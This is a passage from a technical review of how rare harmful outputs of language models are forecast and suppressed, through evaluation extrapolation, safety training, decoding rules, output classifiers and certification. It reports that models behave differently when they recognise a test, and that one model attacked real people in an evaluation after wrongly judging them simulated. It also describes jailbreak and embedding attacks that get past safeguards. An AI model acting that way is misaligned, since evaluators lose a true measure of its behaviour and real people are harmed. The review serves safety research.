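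All these forecasts assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to about 900 times the size of the test. They think much longer extrapolations should work too, because these extend the line only a little further on a logarithmic plot. In the worked example, the riskiest prompt in the test failed one time in 10,000, and the line reaches a failure rate of 50% at about 2.4 billion prompts, which is 2.4 million times the size of the test. A slight bend in the tail or one missing group of prompts could make that forecast badly wrong.

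Users also change. If a high-risk kind of prompt grows from one in 20,000 messages to one in 200 because people share it online, it will cause 100 times as many incidents, even though the query risk of every prompt stays the same. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage or a small public trial, but acknowledge that neither accounts for later changes. They also suggest continuing to measure the highest query risks after release and updating the forecast. This seems to us the more practical use of the method, because each extrapolation could be short.

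An attacker who learns from failed attempts violates the assumption more seriously. The simulated attackers in the 19-substance experiment wrote their prompts without seeing the answers. Someone who sees the answers can keep modifying the most promising prompt, and might find in a few hundred attempts a prompt that random sampling would find once in 100,000. The n in Q(n) then no longer corresponds to the number of attempts. Developers can search for such prompts themselves, but Jones and colleagues warn that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others by searching the wrong kinds of prompts.

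A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in deployment, even when the prompts are representative. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

Anthropic's audits suggest that test awareness often affects what its models do, as cheema explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice that Mythos made. The figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

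If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured failure rate could be far too low. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000 when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of evaluations and in no real conversations, the measured rate will be one in 10,000, a tenth of the real rate. A larger test or a better extrapolation from its results wouldn't help, because every measurement would have the same bias.

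The bias can also go in the opposite direction. During a hacking evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A forecaster who discarded such cases would remove the high scores that the line depends on.

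### Which method answers which question

Some of the methods measure the risk of a prompt the developer already has, while others predict how the model will respond to prompts that nobody has tried yet.

| Method | Question it answers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | How often does this prompt, or this set of prompts, fail? | Needs about 100 failures for a 10% error |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues; Yang and colleagues) | How often does this prompt fail, if failures are rare? | Misses failures that the proposal model rarely produces |
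| Weighted ensemble and twisted sequential Monte Carlo | The same | Little or no gain over direct sampling in several tests |
| Markov chains (Dorman and colleagues) | How likely are extreme values of a score for this prompt? | Needs a score that rises gradually toward the target |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Which of these prompts are riskiest? | Tested on ranking only |
| Beta model (Feng and colleagues) | What share of prompts will fail at least once in N attempts each? | Tested over a tenfold extrapolation |
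| ITGIS and MHIS (Wu and Hilton) | What share of random prompts makes the model produce a given token? | Often return zero for the rarest tokens |
| QLD and GA-AMLS | The same | Tested on small models only |
| Cumulant propagation (Wu and colleagues) | How often does a network's output pass a threshold on random inputs? | Works on wide, untrained networks |
| Observed distribution (Angell and colleagues) | Will any of n new prompts exceed a risk level seen in the test? | Can't predict risks above the highest in the test |
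| Extreme value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | How risky will the worst of n new prompts be, and will any of them produce harm? | Too low if the test misses a rare high-risk group |

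## Which training methods reduce rare harmful outputs?

Many training methods are meant to make harmful outputs less likely, but most published tests measure average failure rates on a few hundred requests. A fall from 20% to 2% on such a test is a real improvement, but we can learn little from it about failures that were already as rare as one in a million.

### Removing harmful text before pretraining

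Most of the probability on fluent harmful text likely comes from similar text in the training data, so developers can try removing that text before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the rest scored at chance on one of two tests of this knowledge, with no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. It also resisted relearning this knowledge during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

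Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

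Both experiments measured average knowledge, and neither sampled a filtered model thousands of times to find out how often it still produces usable instructions. We expect filtering to make such outputs much rarer, because correct instructions contain details that a model can't easily guess. But filtering doesn't teach a model to refuse, so it may still attempt an answer and get it wrong, and a judge that scores only willingness to help would record little improvement.

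Filtering is less useful against behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as abuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. A filtered model can also use dangerous information in its prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they supplied passages containing the answers.

Later training can undo some of the benefit. *No Safe Dose* (2026) studied image generators and found that fine-tuning on only safe images made every model tested produce unsafe images more often, including models trained on filtered data. The paper suggests that fine-tuning made the models more capable and their images more realistic. Language models may not behave the same way, but nearly all chat models are trained further after pretraining.

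Developers can also add safety material to the pretraining text. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested adding regular reflections on safety and reports that the success rate of one set of attacks on the pretrained model, again an average, fell from 9.9% to 1.0%.

### Penalising unwanted tokens

Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for giving probability to a token that developers don't want:

penalty = −log(1 − p)

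where p is the token's probability. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) introduced the method to make generated text less repetitive, and measured average rates of repetition. The penalty is 0.69 when p is one half and about 0.000001 when p is one in a million.

*Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) derives the gradient on the unwanted token's logit, u:

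d(penalty)/du = 1/(1 − p) × p(1 − p) = p

Cross-entropy training already pushes down an unwanted token's probability as strongly as an unlikelihood penalty of equal weight, so adding the penalty doubles the push. The combined push still weakens as the token becomes rare.

Unlikelihood training pushes down hardest on tokens to which the model assigns a probability near 1, so it acts mainly on common mistakes. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that this strong push can destabilise training when the list of unwanted tokens includes ordinary ones such as punctuation.

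Developers can instead minimise log p. Its gradient with respect to the unwanted token's logit is 1 − p, which stays close to 1 however rare the token becomes. But log p has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering p long after the token is too rare to matter. Ren and Sutherland found that pushing down an output that is already unlikely mostly moves probability among the other outputs.

### Recovering from a bad opening

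Ordinary safety training mainly makes a model less likely to begin a harmful answer, while recovery training makes it less likely to continue one it has begun. Qi and colleagues built examples in which an answer begins with harmful text and then switches abruptly to a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, varying the length of the harmful text up to 100 tokens, and mixed in harmless instructions to preserve the model's usual behaviour.

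The method should reduce query risk even if harmful openings stay equally common, because fewer of them would lead to a complete harmful answer.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded before and after training, on 330 harmful instructions.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
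| Adding a suffix found by Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling with varied decoding settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The last row comes closest to measuring the output tail because its attack relies on sampling an unusual opening by chance. Qi and colleagues didn't measure query risk on ordinary prompts. Without an attack, the original model gave no harmful answers to the 330 instructions, so their test couldn't show an improvement.

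A model can also start to refuse and then produce harmful text. Lyu and colleagues therefore insert a harmful passage at an especially damaging point in a refusal and train the model to resume refusing.

Changing the order of training examples can also extend safety beyond the opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* sorts pairs of answers from easy to hard and updates the reference model between stages. Compared with standard DPO, this cut the average rate of harmful answers on three unfamiliar benchmarks from 23.5% to 9.9%. For types of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training data, the rate fell from 29.7% to 7.5%. This is encouraging evidence that training can suppress kinds of harmful answers that are rare in its data, but 7.5% is still far above the rates that matter at deployment scale.

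### Circuit breakers

Some methods act on a model's internal activations instead of its choice of words. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced one of the best known. As O'Brien and colleagues describe it, the method trains the model to keep its original activations on harmless text, and to make its activations on harmful text orthogonal to the original ones, meaning that they point in an unrelated direction. This is meant to scramble the information the model needs to continue, which would make a fluent harmful answer unlikely even after a harmful opening.

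O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breakers suppressed dangerous biology knowledge about as well as filtering did. Combining the two worked well because circuit breakers stopped a filtered model from using dangerous passages in its prompt. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly disabled the circuit breakers but didn't restore the filtered knowledge. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages.

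*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100% attack success rate against models with circuit breakers, achieved by directly changing the numerical vectors that represent the prompt. A user who can only type text can't do this, so the result matters most for models whose weights are public. Like the knowledge tests, the attack doesn't measure how often these models fail by chance.

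### Making rare failures common enough to learn from

Reinforcement learning almost never samples a one-in-a-million behaviour, so it rarely penalises it. Adversarial training searches for failures and adds them to the training data. If the search finds prompts on which the model fails half the time, 100,000 rollouts on those prompts will contain about 50,000 failures.

Ziegler and colleagues (2022) ran an early test on language models in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. They trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets injured, and had people look for injuries it missed. After adversarial training, people working without a special tool took 44 minutes on average to find a missed injury, up from 20. The training made failures harder to find for someone looking, but didn't noticeably change the failure rate on ordinary stories.

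Zhao and colleagues apply the same idea to outputs. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to produce answers that the target model might give and that the reward model scores badly. It aims for the distribution

σ(x) ∝ P(x) · exp(−β · r(x))

where P(x) is the target model's probability of answer x, r(x) is its reward, and β here sets how strongly the distribution favours low scores. This has the same form as the optimum of safety training, with the sign of the reward reversed. RePULSe then lowers log P(x) on the bad answers while ordinary reinforcement learning continues. Zhao and colleagues train the second model with a version of the KL divergence that penalises it for missing any kind of bad answer, since RePULSe can't suppress what the second model never produces.

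RePULSe was tested on chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, and an answer counted as bad if its reward fell below a very low threshold. On prompts held back from training, RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of bad answers than standard reinforcement learning, particularly where bad answers were rarest. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, though that test used only ten prompts.

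This is one of the few experiments that directly measure the rate of uncommon bad outputs, but it has important limits. Each trained version of the larger model gave 10,000 test answers, too few to measure a rate far below one in 10,000. The experiment used the same reward model for training and testing, so the test would miss harmful answers disguised well enough to score highly. Zhao and colleagues add that a model that already gives bad answers only rarely may provide too little signal to train the second model. This could be a serious problem for frontier models, whose remaining failures may be very rare.

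Adversarial training also depends on the search method used. Wu and Hilton note that robustness to one method generally transfers poorly to others. Latent adversarial training tries to avoid this by searching for changes to a model's activations, rather than its prompt, that lead to unwanted outputs, then training the model to behave well despite those changes. This can expose failures for which nobody has found a prompt, although some of the altered activations may never occur with a real prompt.

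### Weighting the worst outcomes

Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average score, so many slightly better answers can make up for one terrible answer. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average over only the worst outcomes. For a score Z and a fraction α, it is the average of the lowest α of scores. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use an equivalent formula that is easier to optimise:

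CVaR(Z) = max over η of [ η − (1/α) · E[max(η − Z, 0)] ]

Here E denotes an average, and the best η is the score that separates the worst α of answers from the rest.

Suppose harmful answers score −90 and α is 1%. Model A gives slightly better ordinary answers than models B and C, but gives harmful ones much more often.

| Model | Ordinary answers score | Harmful answers | Average score | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
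| A | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.90 | 0 |
| B | 9.8 | 1 in a million | 9.80 | 9.79 |
| C | 9.8 | None | 9.80 | 9.80 |

For model A, η is 10, and the formula gives 10 − 100 × (0.001 × 100) = 0. Training on the average would favour A, and training on CVaR would favour B or C. But CVaR barely distinguishes B from C, because it multiplies the weight of a bad answer by at most 1/α, here 100. Concentrating on one-in-a-million failures would require an α of about one in a million, and training would then need about a million samples to include one such failure. CVaR gives more weight to bad answers already sampled in training but does not help find others.

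In *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), training begins on all the data and gradually narrows to the prompts with the worst results. The resulting models produced less toxic text than ordinary RLHF models on difficult prompts and also performed better across the full set of prompts. Liu, Wu and colleagues train a single model that accepts α as a setting, so a developer could choose a small value for medical advice and a larger one for creative writing. In tests with models of up to 8 billion parameters, this approach performed about as well as training a separate model for each value. These tests cover the worst few per cent of scores, so they provide little evidence about much rarer failures.

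A small α also makes training more sensitive to mistakes in the scores. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the factor of 1/α applies to errors too. At an α of 1%, a harmless kind of answer that people wrongly mark as terrible could dominate training.

### Training against an estimated probability

Wu and Hilton propose using an estimate of the failure probability as the training objective. If the estimate is a differentiable function of the model's parameters, gradient descent can lower it directly.

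Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate of its failure probability is a form of adversarial training. The estimate is a weighted average over sampled prompts, and only prompts that cause a failure contribute to it. Lowering the estimate therefore means finding failing prompts and training against them. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero and provides no training signal.

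Estimates that extrapolate from activations don't have this limitation, because they don't require the developer to find a prompt that produces the unwanted token. In the earlier Gaussian Logit Difference example, if training widened the average gap between the highest logit and the unwanted token's logit from 12 to 15 without changing the spread, the estimate would fall from about one in 1.3 million to about one in a billion.

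However, gradient descent might lower the estimate without lowering the true probability. For example, it could make the gap larger and more uniform on typical prompts while leaving a small group of unusual prompts on which the model always fails. An estimation method that is reasonably accurate on an ordinary model could become badly wrong on a model trained to lower its estimates. Wu and Hilton didn't test their proposal. The closest experiment so far is Schwarzer and Niekum's forecastability training, which penalises forecast errors rather than the estimated probability.

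ARC considers latent adversarial training a partial step in this direction because it doesn't need failing prompts either. In effect, it models unseen activations as observed ones plus random noise. A more accurate model of the activations might let training focus on changes that real prompts could cause.

### Refusals and lost abilities

A model that refuses everything has a query risk of zero, so measurements of harm mean little without measurements of usefulness. Suppose a training method eliminated harmful answers that occurred once per million messages, but made the model refuse one in 1,000 harmless requests. At 2.5 billion messages a day, it would prevent about 2,500 harmful answers and cause about 2.5 million needless refusals.

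Some safety-trained models refuse harmless requests. *Beyond Safe Data* describes an earlier model, SafeLM, that refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was inappropriate. It also refused to help with an advertisement for diapers because the product was for children. But the curriculum method kept such refusals at or near zero on a test designed to provoke them.

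The loss of ability can be small. Recovery training lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's win rate against an older model from 51.8% to 49.5%. With circuit breakers, removing the training data that preserves existing refusals made the model more robust but less capable. The loss from filtering is more obvious when the filtered knowledge also has good uses. Rathi and Radford's models lost the ability to answer medical questions and became somewhat worse at predicting biology text, though token filtering harmed biology performance less than document filtering did.

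RePULSe requires training a model to be good at producing harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable version of that model could do serious damage if someone stole or leaked it.

### Before and after

Very few studies measure how often the same model produces rare harmful outputs before and after an intervention. Apart from Zhao and colleagues' work, the most relevant study is *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models with up to 7,200 random variations of each harmful request, such as shuffled letters and changed capitals. For Llama2-7B, the paper's training method reduced the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer from 98% to 14%. The other methods tested also helped, though one left the share at 58%. For Gemma2-2B, the paper's method reduced the share from 82% to 12%, and latent adversarial training reduced it to 10%.

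These are large improvements under heavy testing. But each attempt both changed the wording and sampled a new answer, so the results don't separate harm from rare prompts from harm due to rare outputs to a given prompt. A request that produced no harmful output in 7,200 attempts could still have a risk of up to about one in 2,400 per attempt.

The share of requests that fail at least once can also change without a similar change in the average failure rate. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that training made many requests safe against every jailbreak template tested, while the templates' average success rate barely changed. For example, if there are 100 requests and 100 templates, and each request fails with exactly one template, every request is breakable and the average failure rate is 1%. If training changes this so that one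 request fails with all 100 templates and the others never fail, only 1% of requests are breakable, but the average failure rate is still 1%. This change would frustrate most attackers, but if people sent every combination equally often, the expected number of incidents would be the same.

The number of samples required probably explains part of the shortage of before-and-after studies. Researchers would need about 1.1 billion answers to a single prompt to show by direct sampling that training had cut a query risk from one in a million to one in ten million, with a 10% relative error on each figure. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling method could make such comparisons with far fewer samples at somewhat higher rates, but researchers would probably have to retune it for the retrained model. Its switching technique relies on the target model continuing an unsafe opening, and a model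 with recovery training would often refuse instead.

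## Can decoding rules and filters limit what remains?

Developers can also restrict what reaches the user without changing a model's parameters. A decoding rule limits which tokens the program may draw, and an output filter checks the text and blocks anything it classifies as harmful.

### Cutting off unlikely tokens

At each step, a truncation rule sets some tokens' probabilities to exactly zero, which the softmax never does, and scales up the others to sum to one. The table applies four rules to the textbook example, in which "all", "the", "your" and "that" have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

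| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Kept in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, with k = 2 | The k most probable | "all", "the" |
| Top-p or nucleus, with p = 0.9 | The smallest set of top tokens with a total probability of at least p | "all", "the", "your" |
| Min-p, set to 0.2 | Those at least 0.2 times as probable as the top token | "all", "the", "your" |
| Eta, with ε = 0.0009 | Those above a threshold that depends on entropy | All four |

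*Turning Up the Heat* (2024) describes min-p, which applies its cut-off after the temperature setting. Eta sampling comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who set the threshold at

η = min(ε, √ε · exp(−h))

where h is the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. If 10,000 tokens are equally plausible, exp(−h) is one in 10,000 and the threshold falls to about 3 in a million, so eta sampling keeps them all. A fixed cut-off of 0.0009 would remove every one.

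Top-p can be strict when one token dominates. After the word "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 removes every other continuation. Hewitt and colleagues regard this as a flaw, but it could make refusals more reliable. In the earlier example of a model that opens with "Sure" 0.1% of the time, top-p would remove that opening and its risk. Real refusals can be similarly uniform. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B gave 91 refusals to a set of harmful requests under argmax decoding, and 87 of them began with "I'm sorry, but I".

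Truncation helps much less when a harmful response never needs a very unlikely token. Suppose a model reaches a harmful answer through five successive choices with a probability of 6% each, and every other token in the answer is nearly certain. The probability of the answer is

0.06⁵ ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁷

A rule that keeps every token with a probability above 5% cuts none of the answer's five tokens. It can make the answer more likely, because it scales up the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. If the rule removes 10% of the probability at each of the five steps, the answer becomes about 1.7 times as likely.

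A 5% cut-off is already severe. With a cut-off of 0.09%, a response could pass through five choices at 0.1% each and have a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. These rules remove smoothing noise well, but a rule that only compares probabilities can't distinguish a plausible harmful token from a plausible harmless one.

### Lowering the temperature

A lower temperature reduces the probability of the five-step answer. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens at each step, with probabilities of 94% and 6%, and the answer requires the less likely one every time. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 lowers the 6% to about 0.4%, and the probability of the full answer falls from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻¹².

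But a lower temperature favours whichever token is already most likely. On a prompt where the harmful opening has a probability of 60%, the same change raises it to 69%. The effect on total risk therefore depends on the prompts. *SafeChain* (2025) found that reasoning models became less safe at higher temperatures. One 7-billion-parameter model was scored by counting a request as safe only if several sampled answers were all safe. Its score fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-p and top-k made no significant difference. Larsen's models, by contrast, complied least often at the highest temperature tested.

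Argmax decoding always picks the most likely token, so each prompt either always fails or never does. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 has a 40% chance of a harmful opening that leads to a harmful answer and a 60% chance of a harmless one, while all other prompts have a one in a million risk. Sampling at temperature 1 gives an average risk of about 5 in a million, and argmax decoding would reduce it to zero. If the harmful opening had a 60% chance instead, sampling would give about 7 in a million and argmax decoding 10 in a million.

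*Refusal-Gated Decoding* tests a compromise between argmax decoding and sampling. The program first generates the opening of the argmax answer. If that opening is a refusal, the user gets it, and otherwise the program samples as usual. This protects against unlucky draws on prompts that the model would normally refuse, while keeping answers to other prompts varied. Those other prompts still carry some risk. Among test prompts that drew a harmless answer under argmax decoding, 0.72% to 1.40% of samples at temperature 2 were harmful, depending on the model. The paper calls this risk low. It would be high for a popular assistant, but few products use such a high temperature.

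### When filters miss the same things

With an output filter, the number of harmful responses that users see is the number the model produces multiplied by the filter's miss rate. If a model gives a harmful response with a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the filter misses 1% of them, the probability that a harmful response reaches a user is 10⁻⁷. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is 250 harmful responses a day instead of 25,000.

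This calculation assumes that the filter catches the same share of this model's harmful responses as it caught in its test. That may be too optimistic, because safety training and filters tend to work best on the same obvious cases. Suppose that 99% of the harmful responses in the test were obvious and 1% were disguised, and that the filter misses 0.1% of the obvious ones and 90% of the disguised ones. It then misses about 1% of the harmful responses in the test. Now suppose safety training removes nearly all the obvious responses from the model's output, so that a third of the remaining harmful responses are disguised. The same filter misses 30% of these remaining responses, which leaves a risk of 3 × 10⁻⁶, or 7,500 harmful responses a day.

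Developers should therefore measure a filter's miss rate on harmful outputs from the trained model, which are hard to collect because they are rare. The proposal models built for importance sampling could supply them, if developers keep the importance weights. Without those weights, they would measure the miss rate on the proposal model's mix of failures rather than the trained model's.

### Constitutional Classifiers

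Anthropic has published the most detailed results on filters of this kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution. They use a language model to generate examples of both, then train two classifiers on the examples. One classifies the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

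Sharma and colleagues measured each layer's effect on a sample of prompts from people Anthropic had paid to attack the system. The prompts were attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model without safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the harmful answers that got past the input classifier. The researchers don't report the output classifier's results alone in this comparison, so we can't tell whether the two classifiers made independent mistakes.

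That version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a product unusable. A later version for the same topics refused about 1.74%. A third, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%.

The software around a classifier can fail too. One fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, so a tester seemed to have beaten the system completely.

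*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, which uses a classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. The system also saves computation by checking in two stages. A linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's own activations, monitors all traffic with almost no extra computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The table compares this production system with earlier versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

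| System | Computation (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and well supported, but the evidence for better protection is weaker because the vulnerability counts are small. If the production system were no better than the one in the first row, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

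These vulnerability rates are also not miss rates, because they are calculated over all queries from people trying to break the system, most of which would have failed without any classifier. The closest figure to a miss rate is about 1.4%, the share of about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks that the probe alone let through. Neither paper measures how often the classifiers miss a harmful answer that a model gives by chance to an ordinary prompt.

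Cunningham and colleagues examined whether different filters make the same mistakes. On recorded attacks, the scores of the probe and an external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with one external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external ones, while using less compute. This is good evidence that developers should choose filters that work in different ways. The result doesn't establish how strongly a filter's misses are correlated with failures of the model's own safety training.

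Even a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 1.25 million refusals a day on 2.5 billion daily messages. If only one in 100,000 messages warrants refusal, at least 49 of every 50 refusals would be mistakes.

### Do filters hit a floor?

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) argues that filters of limited power can't bring the harmful rate to zero. The paper assumes that safety training preserves the model's support and that the filter is bounded, meaning it can query the model at most q times per prompt, for example by sampling q answers. Its proposition states that for each q there is a positive constant that the harmful rate can't fall below with any such filter.

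The proposition can't be right as written, because a filter that refuses everything makes no queries, fits the definition and has a harmful rate of zero. It needs a further condition, such as requiring the filter to return one of the model's answers. Even then, support alone gives a very weak limit. If each answer to a prompt has a 42% chance of being harmful, a filter that recognises harm perfectly and can choose from 16 answers fails only when all 16 are harmful, which happens about once in a million times.

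The main difficulty is recognising harm, and two further theorems address it. One uses cryptography to construct models whose harmful answers depend on a secret key. No efficient filter without the key can come close to an ideal filter, which removes every harmful answer and leaves the rest unchanged. The construction shows such models can exist, but gives no reason to think ordinary chat models resemble them. The other theorem gives a lower bound on the harmful rate proportional to d/m, where d measures how complex the set of harmful outputs is and m is the number of queries. This bound goes to zero as m grows, so it doesn't imply a fixed minimum rate. The appendix only sketches the proofs.

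The simplest filter in the experiments samples q answers, scores each for risky keywords and returns the lowest-scoring one. The prompts are adversarial, and many are about hacking. The table shows the share of returned answers that the study's judge labelled harmful.

| Model | q = 1 | q = 16 | q = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
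| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues describe this as a plateau above zero, and the other filters they tested show a similar pattern. But the largest model's rate still fell by a quarter between the last two columns, so it is too early to say where it would level off.

Errors by the judge could also produce a plateau. The judge is a list of rules that checks for signs of compliance, such as step-by-step instructions and hacking terms, and for signs of refusal. A good answer about how to defend a website might contain both instructions and hacking terms, and keyword rules make the same mistake on the same kind of text every time. If the judge labels every reasonable answer to 9% of the prompts as harmful, the measured rate will never fall below 9%, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. Random errors would matter less, at least for a filter whose scores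 roughly agree with the judge's, because the judge would usually label at least one of the 64 answers correctly.

A systematic error rate of 9% is quite plausible. The 26% needed to explain the whole plateau for the smallest model is less plausible, so that model probably does give some harmful answers that the filter misses. The judge could also be missing harmful answers, in which case the true rates would be higher. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that they used rules instead of human ratings. Having people read a few hundred of the answers returned at q = 64 would do much to settle the question.

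### A limit that holds for every prompt

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee. Domain certification is for products that should discuss only one subject, such as a medical chatbot. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, pair a general model L with a small guide model G, which they train only on text about the permitted subject. The general model drafts an answer y to a prompt x, and the system releases it only if

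log₂ [ L(y | x) / G(y) ] ≤ k · N

where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k sets the strictness. Otherwise the system tries again, up to T times in total, and then abstains. For every possible prompt, this ensures that

P(y | x) ≤ T · 2^(k·N) · G(y)

If L(y | x) is greater than 2^(k·N) · G(y), the system never releases y. Otherwise, each try produces y with a probability of at most 2^(k·N) · G(y). There are at most T tries, so the probability of releasing y is at most T · 2^(k·N) · G(y). This limit doesn't depend on the prompt x because the guide doesn't receive it, so no jailbreak can raise the limit.

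Suppose k is 5, T is 1, and the guide gives a 20-token off-topic answer an average probability of 2⁻⁸ per token. The limit is then 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸. For an on-topic answer with an average of 2⁻³ per token, the limit is above 1, so it has no effect.

However, the limit applies to each exact text separately. Emde and colleagues suggest that a developer who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year should aim for a limit of about 10⁻⁹. That would be enough if only a few off-topic responses were possible. If a million were possible, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹, the total probability per request would be one in 1,000, or about 315,000 off-topic responses a year. Adding up the limits over all forbidden texts would give a bound on query risk, but nobody can list them all. The researchers instead check the limit on a finite set of off-topic examples.

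The method also rejects some useful answers. With a limit of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic example, the medical system rejected 15% of on-topic answers. Its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7% when rejected answers were counted as wrong. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the score fell to 47.7%.

The guarantee is only useful if the guide gives very low probability to everything the developer wants to prevent. It's reasonable to expect this for tax fraud advice from a medical chatbot, but not for a wrong drug dose, because a small guide model is likely to give wrong and correct doses similar probabilities. The guide also doesn't take the prompt as input, so answers that fit the subject but not the question can pass. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower.

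### Releasing only what several models would write

Consensus sampling doesn't require a definition of harm. It draws on several models, some of which may be unsafe, without knowing which ones. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use k models and assume that at least s of them are safe. Each round has two steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer y from it.
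2. Compute the probability that every model gives to y. Release y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.

If no answer gets through in R rounds, the system abstains. An answer that only one model considers likely will rarely pass, because the s smallest probabilities will be tiny. The guarantee is

risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

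The bound holds for each prompt and for any set of outputs we might call harmful. In a single round, the chance of releasing y is the average of all k probabilities multiplied by the ratio in step 2, which equals the average of the s smallest probabilities. This can't exceed the average probability that the s safest models give to y. Summing over all harmful outputs and then over R rounds gives the bound.

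With three models, two of which have a risk of one in a million, ten rounds give a risk of at most one in 100,000, even if every output of the third model is harmful. The method therefore limits the damage from a bad model, but this bound is ten times the risk of using one of the good models alone, which would require knowing which models are good. If all the models share a weakness, the bound rises with their shared risk. Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks work on many current models, so they expect the method to be more useful against hidden faults in one model than against jailbreaks.

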